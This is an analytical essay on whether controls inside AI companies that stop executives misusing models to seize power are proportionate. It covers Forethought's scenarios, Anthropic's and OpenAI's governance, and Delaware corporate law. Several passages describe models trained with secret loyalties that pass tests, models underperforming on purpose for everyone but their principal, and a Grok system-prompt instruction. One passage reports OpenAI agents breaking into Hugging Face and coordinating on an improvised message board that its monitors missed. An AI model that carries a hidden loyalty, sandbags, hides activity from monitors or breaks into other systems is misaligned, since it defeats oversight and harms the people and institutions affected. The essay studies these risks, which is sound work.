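# Proportionality objections to controls against power grabs inside AI companies

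## The controls and the danger they address

Internal controls against power grabs are rules, technical limits and reviews inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company that would keep its own executives and staff from using its models to seize political or comparable power. The proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies use new models internally, often for months, before the public gets access. During this period, which researchers call internal deployment, a few people have a capability that nobody outside the company has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list such controls in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since recommended restraints that would apply to chief executives,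 but it has not committed to adopting them alone. It remains open whether such controls are proportionate, meaning that the protection is worth the lost time and the new powers that come with it.

### What counts as a power grab

A power grab means gaining political, military or comparable power by unlawful or deceptive means that escape the usual checks. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. An executive who used an unreleased model to break into a defence ministry's network in order to control it would be attempting a power grab. So would an engineer who trained a model to work secretly for him after the company sold it to a government.

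Neither commercial success, however large, nor open lobbying counts as a power grab. A company that grows rich because customers prefer its product gains influence in plain view, where competitors, regulators and legislators can respond. Accidents are a separate problem. When a model does damage that no one intended, the remedy is to improve the model or supervise it more closely rather than to restrain the chief executive.

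Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Forethought concedes that some of the misuse it fears shades into legal activity such as lobbying, and that a single session with a model may not reveal which is taking place. Finding a weakness in a network involves the same work whether the person plans to repair it or exploit it. Training a hidden allegiance into a model may not in itself be a crime, so the definition has to include deception as well as illegality.

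### Three risk factors

People who seize states have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that check. The most alarming cases involve armies and governments, which company rules can't reach, but Forethought also describes one inside a developer. The company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management rejects them, saying they would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused, including an order to tamper with the next model.

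Such tampering could train a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The model would do its normal work and pass its tests, then act for its principal when it had the opportunity. Forethought worries more about a loyalty passing from one generation of models to the next than about a single compromised model. If a company's internal systems train their successors, the loyalty can spread to later models and eventually to products that governments and armed forces buy. In 2025 Forethought judged that slipping a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because the training would take a large amount of technical work. Automated research would weaken that protection, because an executive with sole command of capable AI researchers would need no human accomplices, and outside auditors with weaker AI tools might miss the result.

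Exclusive access means that only a few people can use a capability that would help them gain power, such as political strategy, weapons design or hacking. It can arise for respectable reasons, as when a company restricts its models to fewer staff as they grow more dangerous. The chief executive may then ask for unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and Forethought doubts that employees could easily prevent it. Automation further reduces the number of people with access, since researchers replaced by AI no longer need accounts. A security measure that exempts one person can therefore lower the risk of theft while raising the risk of a power grab.

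These dangers reinforce one another. Sole access to the best research systems makes a model's secret loyalty easier to hide, and a secretly loyal model can give its principal exclusive access to its full capabilities by performing badly for everyone else.

Forethought published this argument in April 2025, and it concerns AI systems far more capable than those that existed then. It is based on illustrative scenarios and laboratory demonstrations in which models conceal their aims, rather than on any known attempt by an AI executive to seize power. Two of the risk factors, loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties, threaten a state mainly once governments or armies rely on the systems. Exclusive access does not require such deployment, so it is probably the danger that controls inside a company would have to address soonest.

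### The proposed controls in a working day

The proposals center on seven controls, which proponents want in place before models can give real help to someone plotting a power grab. Some of these controls would burden an ordinary researcher much more than others.

The lightest control is an internal usage policy that lists what nobody in the company, including executives, may do with its models. Forethought also proposes training some of the rules into the models, so that a system for AI research refuses to help anyone get around security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model. A researcher who builds coding benchmarks would hardly notice, but one who studies hidden loyalties probably would, because the model might refuse her legitimate experiments until somebody granted an exemption.

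Logging and review apply to everyone. The company stores what staff ask its models and what the models produce, and reviewers search the records afterwards, with or without AI help. Forethought wants reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions and to know each user's role and duties, because heavy use of a hacking tool is less suspicious from the security team than from an executive. A researcher loses little time to these controls, but she works knowing that someone may read the transcript, and she sometimes has to explain an odd experiment. The controls also give power to anyone who can search the records.

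Multi-party authorisation, a rule that sensitive actions need approval from two or more people, would apply to guardrail-free (or "helpful-only") models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers use these models to find out, among other things, how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. Under the rule, a researcher would state her purpose and wait for a second person to agree, which might take minutes or overnight. Forethought mentions two alternatives: allowing access only through an interface that records each use, or not training such models at all. It also admits a gap, since technical staff constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further for some purpose), and any such run could remove the safeguards. Restricting only the official guardrail-free model would not prevent this, while restricting all fine-tuning would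 also hinder ordinary research.

Separation of duties divides the work of making a model so that no person or team controls every stage. The researcher who assembles training data could not also start the final training run and approve the release. Forethought adds that several people should review all code that goes into development. To detect later tampering, it also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Fingerprinting adds no work for the researcher, but code review takes time from her and her reviewers, and it takes more as the amount of code grows.

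Even a well-divided process could produce a compromised model, so some proposals include audits for secret loyalties. Auditors would examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the change history of the code that produced it. Researchers would have to keep that history in a form outsiders could follow, and a release might wait for the audit's result. The reliability of such audits is uncertain. Forethought calls for more research on detection, and warns that if a leading project audits itself with its own AI systems, those systems may have secret loyalties too.

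Internal and external auditors also check that the company runs its controls as it claims. Forethought prefers independent outsiders for the search for secret loyalties, but if a company refuses them full access, Forethought would accept an internal team with more access and outsiders with less. It also proposes live exercises in which a designated team tries to obtain a guardrail-free model or plant a loyalty under realistic conditions. A researcher would face occasional interviews and requests for records, and could not always tell whether a colleague's strange request was a test.

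The last control is a standing board committee to which auditors and security staff can report without going through the chief executive. Forethought calls for strong, independent boards with oversight authority, and such a committee is one way to provide that. It would almost never affect a researcher's daily work, though she could write to it if she suspected her boss's boss.

### Adopted and recommended at the end of 2026

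Anthropic recommends restraints on chief executives but has not committed to adopting them regardless of what its competitors do. The central table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the restraints on executives are among the recommendations. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic writes, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access would get no significant help towards catastrophic harm. The company expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing it.

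Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it makes two conditional promises. If it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations, and delay development as needed while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can already show they contain the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi made a related complaint about version 3.0, that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

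The condition for the recommendation has since been met, at least by Anthropic's forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company amended its share prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. In a document dated one day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

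On its own, Anthropic plans to watch the development process more closely. Its goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a target date of 1 January 2027. Roadmap goals are public aims against which the company grades itself, not hard commitments. A chief executive counts as an insider like any other, but it is hard to say who would act on an alert about him.

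Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, give final approval to the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching guarantee for reports about the chief executive. Its provisions for outside audit are more developed. The company undertakes to commission an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether it followed its own procedures, and the trust can request an external review of a risk report.

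Several other measures restrain insiders but are not aimed at power grabs. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 for multi-party authorisation of access to model weights, mandatory code review and an insider threat programme, mainly to protect against theft and intrusion. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, which set the protection against theft for models able to help people make chemical or biological weapons. It reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks from those weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the monitoring of internal use and the review of code changes among the defences against misaligned models. The company also claims there that the risk from deliberately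 engineered misalignment, the category closest to a secret loyalty, is low.

In the autumn, Anthropic added one control and dropped another. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it now signs all its internal model traffic, as part of a technique for checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could expose a swapped or altered model, but not a loyalty trained in from the start. Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against its published principles for Claude, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Most recently, on 30 November, it announced that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones and delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Neither step restricts an executive's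 other uses of a model.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that its four layers of control include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Proponents of restraints on executives ask for much the same controls, but the accord applies them mainly to how models behave. A company could probably satisfy the accord and still let its chief executive use a guardrail-free model alone.

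### The proportionality test

A real danger does not justify every precaution against it. When a government limits a right, judges in many countries ask four questions: whether the aim is legitimate, whether the restriction serves that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. This proportionality test has no legal force when applied to a company's rules for its own staff, but it helps distinguish different objections to those rules.

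A firm might require two signatures on any payment above $50,000 to prevent embezzlement, which is plainly a legitimate aim. The rule serves that aim because a dishonest finance director now needs an accomplice. Having an accountant review the bank statements each month would be milder, but that is an after-the-fact check, which punishes or reverses an act once somebody discovers it, and by then the money may be abroad. The second signature is a before-the-fact check, which prevents the theft or makes it harder. It might take a few minutes on a dozen payments a month. The rule would fail if the limit were $50, because staff would spend their days countersigning taxi receipts for almost no extra protection. It would also fail if the chief executive were exempt, because it would no longer bind the person best placed to move the money.

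Few published authors have objected to these specific controls, and the strongest objections adapt arguments from related fields such as corporate law. The first objection is that existing law and democratic institutions already restrain executives, so the company needs no further controls. The second is that the controls slow research more than their protection justifies. The third is that they give new power to the people or bodies that administer them, and so may recreate the danger they are meant to prevent.

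## The case for controls inside the company

Proponents of internal controls argue that seizing power has always taken many people, any of whom could refuse or report the plan, and that capable AI could do their work instead. They add that the first systems able to do so will exist inside a frontier developer, where outsiders may learn of them late. Since nobody may be able to reverse a successful power grab, they conclude that some checks must operate beforehand, inside the company that holds the models. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

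### The people a power grab needs

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson, the first author of Forethought's report, explained how coups work by drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, so most side with whoever seems likely to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of open resistance to make the claim credible. A tenth of an army can sometimes win over the rest. The new rulers still have to run the country, though, and Davidson mentioned a case in Ghana where discontent across society led the military to hand power back to a more democratic regime.

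People can stop a power grab by refusing to join it, or by withholding their work afterwards. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and says they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons would have whatever loyalties their makers or commanders gave them. Davidson thinks a power grab could succeed if 10% of them were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

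Davidson applies the same reasoning to the company itself. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that hundreds of people help to develop a frontier model, so anyone who wanted to make it serve his own ends would have to get past colleagues who might notice and report him. Once AI systems can do the research, one person at the top could have them make the change without any other human's help. Davidson also estimated that a developer could use the computing power on which it trained a system to run hundreds of millions of copies, each as good as the best humans at the relevant work. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that power would have the equivalent of a million people working on his plot.

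If AI systems take over each team's work but people still oversee every team, the company keeps many potential witnesses to a power grab, whereas it has none if one person oversees all the systems. Rules requiring multi-party authorisation and separation of duties would preserve a check that a large human staff now provides without anyone planning it.

The historical half of this argument is strong, but the half about AI is a forecast that depends on a demanding condition. If AI systems do nine-tenths of a company's research, the chief executive still has to deal with the people who do the rest, and any of them can call a journalist. But this check probably weakens well before it disappears, because a smaller staff is easier to select, watch and pay.

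### What outsiders cannot see

A company's most capable system is usually one that the public has not yet used. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that commercial incentives will widen the gap between internal and public systems, and that some systems may never be released. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a system that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on the market. The first company to automate its research can also pull further ahead of its competitors.

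Stix and colleagues distinguish between who can reach an internal system and what those people may do with it. Access might extend to the whole company, to selected teams or only to a few leaders. Restricting access reduces some kinds of misuse, but it also means fewer people know what the system can do. When only a few leaders have access and strong non-disclosure agreements are in place, Stix and colleagues expect little or no meaningful oversight.

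They also identify a more mundane weak point, the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. An employee who could rewrite it freely could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. As a loosely related example, they cite a report, seemingly confirmed by an xAI engineer, that the chatbot Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That was far from a power grab, and it came to light in a product the public could use. A purely internal system would have no outside users to notice a similar instruction.

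Rapid progress would make the gap more serious. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Because 9 = 3 × 3, the company would make two years' progress at the old pace in one year. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would take a 27-fold yearly gain. The calculation assumes the boost and gives no evidence that it will occur. If it did, a delay of a few months between internal use and public release would hide twice as much progress as before.

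Outsiders might also lose the signals they now rely on. Governments and analysts can track chip purchases and data centre construction, but progress from better software may not leave such traces. Stix and colleagues conclude that a company, or a small group within it, could accumulate power that would be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside".

That conclusion may be too strong for a company that still employs thousands of people. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that employees move between developers so often that news of a radical change in how one developer built its models would probably leak. Davidson agreed that staff talk, and thought that asking employees to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. He attributed this protection to developers being made up of humans with ties to the rest of society. Automation would remove those humans, so the protection could fail just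 when the systems became most dangerous.

Like Forethought, Stix and colleagues argue from scenarios about future systems and have no observed cases. They acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their models internally today. This lack of public information somewhat supports their claim that outsiders see too little, but it also means they cannot show how often anyone abuses internal access.

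### Why the checks must come early

Courts survive most corporate wrongdoing, so a judge can imprison a fraudulent executive years later, and that prospect deters others. Forethought argues that a successful AI-enabled coup could remove that possibility. The new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems, which would weaken strikes and disobedience, and use such systems to hold power indefinitely. The discontent that restored a more democratic government in Ghana might then achieve nothing. After-the-fact checks could still deter someone who expects to fail, or catch him early, so the risk of irreversibility is only a reason for a society not to rely on them alone.

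Controls inside the company also matter because a plot could begin there, and the company's own systems may hold the only record of a tampered training run or an unmonitored session with a model without guardrails. Armed forces inspect what they buy, but Forethought warns that this may come too late, because compromised systems inside the developer could have put great effort into making the product pass. Stix and colleagues find a precedent in other industries' rules for research on dangerous materials, including biological agents, toxins and new chemical substances. The rules they reviewed include limits on internal access and use, risk assessments and the disclosure of safety information.

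This reasoning supports controls that operate inside the company, but not necessarily leaving the company to design and police them. Stix and colleagues address their advice to developers because their report is limited in scope, and say they are not taking a position on where best to intervene in future. Forethought wants governments to require its measures through procurement, regulation and legislation.

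The two groups agree on much of what a company should do. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers:

- extend their safety policies to internal use, with tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) before that use begins;
- set rules for who may use which systems, with tiers of access;
- create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise these decisions and enforce the rules;
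- share critical information with cleared staff and government agencies;
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

Much of this resembles Forethought's proposals for usage rules, monitoring and strong boards. The emphasis differs because Stix and colleagues worry as much about a model escaping human control as about a human misusing one.

The recommendations differ on access, however. Stix and colleagues would grant it according to need and perhaps security clearance, which tends to reduce the number of users. Forethought is concerned about exclusive access and wants more people to have it. It proposes giving employees from several teams, outside auditors and evaluation bodies the same research capabilities as the leadership. For AI systems skilled in political strategy, it would make access public where possible, and otherwise include board members and representatives of all political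 parties among the users. A company could reconcile the two approaches by restricting dangerous uses to a few people while ensuring that no single team or executive has exclusive access to a capability. But a rule that simply cuts the number of users could satisfy Stix and colleagues' recommendation while making access more exclusive.

### Controls that a leader could remove

If the chief executive is the threat, he may be able to abolish the controls that constrain him. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

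A leader who wants to scrap an established control has to explain why, which is harder when the control is well justified and barely slows anyone down. Forethought therefore treats efficiency as something that helps protect a control from removal. Removing a control may also attract attention, although Forethought does not make this point explicitly. For example, an executive who abolishes the requirement for a second signature on access to a guardrail-free model alerts everyone who used to sign.

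Removing a control can look ordinary. Anthropic stopped its routine check of training data because the check had turned up nothing new. There is no sign of a bad motive, but a leader with one could give the same reason. Controls against rare events will usually find nothing, so people can always argue that they are useless.

Some controls also cannot be removed without other people's consent. A government cannot rewrite the terms on which it buys a model without the seller, and a company that has promised outsiders information or a veto will meet resistance if it takes them back. This is probably Forethought's strongest reason, but it applies least to a purely internal rule. Forethought notes that company policies are easier than laws to establish and to remove. This is a reason to write internal controls into contracts, or to give outsiders a right to know when those controls change.

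Another reason for controls is that many would-be power-seekers may be opportunists. Forethought suspects that they would take an easy opening but would not work for years to create one. If so, controls could prevent most attempts even though a determined leader could defeat them. In one of Stix and colleagues' scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to a new system, and their use of it may drift from benign purposes towards personal ones. Similarly, Davidson told AXRP that he thinks it quite likely that company leaders will use AI to gain a little more influence, but he is much less sure that any of them would take an egregious step. Logs and required approvals force an executive to take such a step earlier, by knowingly disabling a control while still far from gaining power. However, neither Forethought nor Davidson tests this claim about motives,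 and a single determined leader could be enough for disaster.

Finally, Forethought appeals to self-interest. While leaders don't know which of them will be able to seize power, they all have reason to want protection against whoever can. Philosophers call this choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. The head of a company in close competition with four others has more to fear from their success than to hope from his own. But this incentive weakens as the likely winner becomes clearer, and a leader whose company has pulled far ahead may decide that the controls now protect everyone except him. The argument therefore mainly supports adopting controls early, while the race is close.

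### Davidson's 10%

When AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he answered 10% but called the number "very made up". In explaining the estimate, he said it seemed fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent systems, that control over those systems will be concentrated in the companies or the government, and that company leaders will want somewhat more power. He was more doubtful that a key executive would decide to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that the plan would work.

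To turn these doubts into a number, Davidson suggested two steps with a probability of 40% each, which multiply to 16%. He treated this as roughly in the same range as 10%. Small changes in the estimates matter, since two steps at 30% give 9% and two at 20% give 4%. In the same answer, he wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come through the company or through the head of state and his government, and perhaps the probabilities of the two routes should be added.

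The figure is therefore one well-informed person's hunch. It has no end date, and it includes the risk from presidents who use state power for their own ends, which a company's internal rules would do little to reduce. It also already allows for the chance that the world recognizes the danger and puts checks in place before a secret loyalty becomes feasible. The figure doesn't directly show the benefit of internal controls. Comparing that benefit with the cost of the controls requires knowing the risk from insiders alone and the share of it that the controls would remove.

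### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic can accept that every step is possible and still think the whole sequence very unlikely. Much of the support for this reply comes from Davidson himself, who told AXRP that a company faces a technical hurdle that a head of state does not. A president can openly demand loyal systems and claim a legitimate reason, but an executive has to hide the loyalty in a model that customers, colleagues and auditors will test. The loyalty also has to stay hidden, because someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy and expose the scheme. Deleting the records of the training data might itself look suspicious.

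A loyal model would still not give an executive control of an army. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, with contractors reviewing the designs and security services already looking for foreign tampering. Filan added that an executive who has built a model capable of hiding its loyalty should worry about what it might be hiding from him. Davidson was not persuaded that this would stop a company already confident in its tests, but he agreed that fear of a disloyal model would make some leaders hesitate.

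If these obstacles reduce the probability of each of the two doubtful steps to 10%, the product is 1%, a tenth of Davidson's headline figure. More obstacles would lower it further, though a sceptic should avoid counting the same difficulty twice. The steps are linked, since an executive is more likely to attempt a takeover when his AI systems give him good reason to think it will work.

A different reply concerns how fast AI will spread. The best-known version is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It draws on earlier technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain. The essay's central claim, as quoted by the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this does not require "drastic policy interventions or technical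 breakthroughs".

That view is about AI and society in general, but it affects the argument here. If ministries and armies take decades to automate, the people who can refuse an order will still be there, and legislators will have time to respond. If several companies also reach similar capabilities, none will have exclusive access for long. Davidson agrees that this last point matters. He thinks even two independent developers would reduce the risk considerably, because each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties, and a military could let one company's system shut down the other's.

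Slow adoption is less reassuring when the danger is inside the developer, because the people who built a model can use it before it spreads through the economy. Developers are also likely to adopt their own tools first, and Anthropic's forecast-based statement in November that it had met its AI research threshold suggests that the lag inside a developer may be short. Slow adoption elsewhere could widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders can do. But it would also give outsiders longer to close that gap, and it would leave fewer automated systems for an executive with a capable model to hack or command.

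Someone who finds the coup scenarios far-fetched could still accept some of the controls. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued that backdoors and excessive access also matter because foreign governments, political extremists and self-interested individuals could exploit them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that technology companies do not normally guard against their own staff and chief executive in this way, whereas banks and armed forces might. Logs, code review and a second approval for sensitive access would help against a spy or a thief, whatever the probability of a coup. This is a weaker reason for rules that bind the chief executive, who seldom has reason to steal from his own company, so the case for those rules depends much more on the danger of a power grab.

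## Whether corporate law already restrains executives

A chief executive who secretly used his company's models for his own political ends would probably breach his existing duties under American law. Executives owe their company duties of loyalty and care, and diverting its assets to a private project violates the duty of loyalty. The board can dismiss him without going to court, and shareholders can sue him on the company's behalf. These remedies burden only wrongdoers, while logs and second approvals burden thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Under the proportionality test, the new controls are unnecessary because a milder measure already exists.

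Corporate lawyers do not seem to have used this argument against controls on AI models. It applies the ordinary law of Delaware, where most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated.

### The duties an executive owes

The duty of loyalty bars corporate officers from using their position or the company's property to further private interests. The classic case is Guth v. Loft (1939). Charles Guth, the president of a confectionery company called Loft, acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself in 1931 and built it up with Loft's money, staff and premises. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that he hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. A chief executive who ran a personal project on his AI company's chips would be in much the same position as Guth.

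The duty of care is weaker. Directors and officers have to inform themselves before they decide, but judges are reluctant to second-guess them. Under the business judgment rule, which the same court stated in Aronson v. Lewis (1984), a judge presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who merely think a decision foolish will lose. The presumption does not protect directors who have a personal stake in the decision or act in bad faith, but it would probably protect a board that discussed giving the chief executive unmonitored access to a new model and unwisely agreed to it.

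The duty to oversee the company's risks comes closest to requiring internal controls. It goes back to Caremark (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. According to the National Law Review, directors must set up effective reporting systems or controls and monitor them, so that the board deals with "red flags" of misconduct. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty but limited liability to bad faith, so directors who try to oversee the company but do it badly are not liable. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the court let a claim proceed after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, although ice cream was the company's whole business.

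Until 2023 it was unclear whether this duty also bound officers. On 25 January of that year, in a shareholder suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against the company's head of human resources. The law firm Goodwin (2023) describes the ruling as the first in Delaware to hold expressly that officers owe the duty. According to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*, an officer must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems within his own area, and must either deal with red flags or report them upwards. An officer who harasses staff also breaches the duty of loyalty, because he is not acting in what he believes to be the company's interest. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so in principle his duty under the ruling is broader than any other officer's.

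The same litigation shows how hard such claims are to win. On 1 March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against the directors because, as JD Supra reports, the shareholders had not pleaded facts suggesting bad faith. The claim against the officer then failed too. The law firm Duane Morris attributes this to the demand futility rule, which decides whether shareholders or the board control a company's lawsuit.

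### The chief executive and the legislators

Suppose four legislators support a bill to let government inspectors into frontier AI developers, and the chief executive of one developer wants them out of office. He opens an account that isn't logged and works for three weeks with a version of an unreleased model that has no guardrails. The model compiles files on the legislators' debts and families, writes letters from fake constituents, and plans a dozen sham local groups to attack the four before their next primaries. The work uses $200,000 of computing time, and nobody else at the company knows.

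Whether the executive has breached a duty depends partly on his reasons. If he is pursuing a grudge or a political career, he has used company property for himself, as Guth did. He will more likely argue that the bill would have harmed the company, and companies may lawfully spend money on politics. That defence fails if the plan involves crimes such as hacking, because Delaware courts treat an executive who knowingly breaks the law as disloyal even if the company profits. A plan that is deceptive but legal is harder to challenge. His clearest breach may then be hiding it from the directors, because officers must tell directors what they need to know. If the board had approved the same plan as good for business, shareholders might have no claim.

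Enforcement also requires someone to discover the misconduct. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the court noted that the board depends on the officers who run the company day to day for timely information. In the scenario considered here, the culprit is the most senior of those officers. Without a log, discovery would depend on a careless remark, a leak after the campaign began, or an engineer who wondered about the computing bill.

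Companies can miss much more conspicuous activity on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Staff had noticed the agents using an improvised message board as early as May but had not grasped its significance, and the company's monitors did not run on the evaluations involved. No executive was hiding anything in that case, and an executive who was trying to hide three weeks of quiet research could probably have kept it secret for longer.

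Once the plan is known, the company can sue, but its board decides whether to. A shareholder who wants to sue in the company's name must first ask the directors, or show that asking would be futile because at least half of them could not judge the request impartially. If most of the directors are independent, the decision stays with them, and they may prefer a quiet resignation to a public trial. The four legislators cannot sue under corporate law, since the chief executive owed his duties to the company. They might have other claims, such as defamation.

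A Court of Chancery judge could order the chief executive to stop, and in an emergency could do so within days. The executive might also have to repay any gains and compensate the company. But the court would base damages on the company's loss, which could be $200,000 of computing time plus legal fees and lost customers, and would not count any harm to the legislators' careers or to the legislature.

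A full case takes years. Guth finally lost eight years after he acquired Pepsi. Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream made people ill in 2015, and four years later the Delaware Supreme Court was still deciding whether the suit could go forward. The McDonald's suit, filed in 2021 over events that went back to 2015, ended in 2023 without a trial. The law would therefore work best against a chief executive caught early and with proof. But a board can dismiss him the same day, so the board's power to dismiss him matters more in practice than a lawsuit.

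### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman of the board and resigned the same day. By 18 November, sources were reporting that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November the board instead named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, the second in three days.

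On 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and by the next day he was chief executive again. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman regained his own board seat only later.

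Defenders of existing law can point out that the dismissal itself worked. The directors needed no court order or shareholder vote, and because they sat on the board of a nonprofit, they were freer than most directors to ignore investors. Yet the decision lasted five days. It was reversed because the staff could leave together and a rich partner was ready to hire them, not because of a legal defect or a shareholder vote.

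This also complicates Davidson's argument that a large workforce is a check on its leader. Employees can refuse to help an executive, but here almost all of them protected one, though they were not defending a known abuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without publishing an example that might have persuaded the staff. A board with transcripts of a chief executive planning a campaign against legislators would have had a much better chance of persuading them. Logging and review would give directors such evidence, so these controls could strengthen the legal power that critics say makes the controls unnecessary.

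### OpenAI under its agreements with two states

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead after securing 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, holds 26% of its equity, and can appoint and remove all of its directors. When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

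The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. That is better evidence of a working check than anything OpenAI could show in 2023. The agreements also give state officials a role that ordinary corporate law doesn't, because an attorney general could act for the public without being a shareholder if the company broke its promises.

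The committee's independence and resources are less impressive. Not For Private Gain found that, as of its writing in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month and is only a non-voting observer at the business, which appears to meet the states' one-year deadline for naming a second such director. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model.

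These powers would do little about the campaign against the legislators, because halting a release has no effect on a model that the chief executive uses privately. The committee also oversees safety and security in model development, but OpenAI has not published its definitions of those terms, so it is unclear whether they cover an executive's political use of a model.

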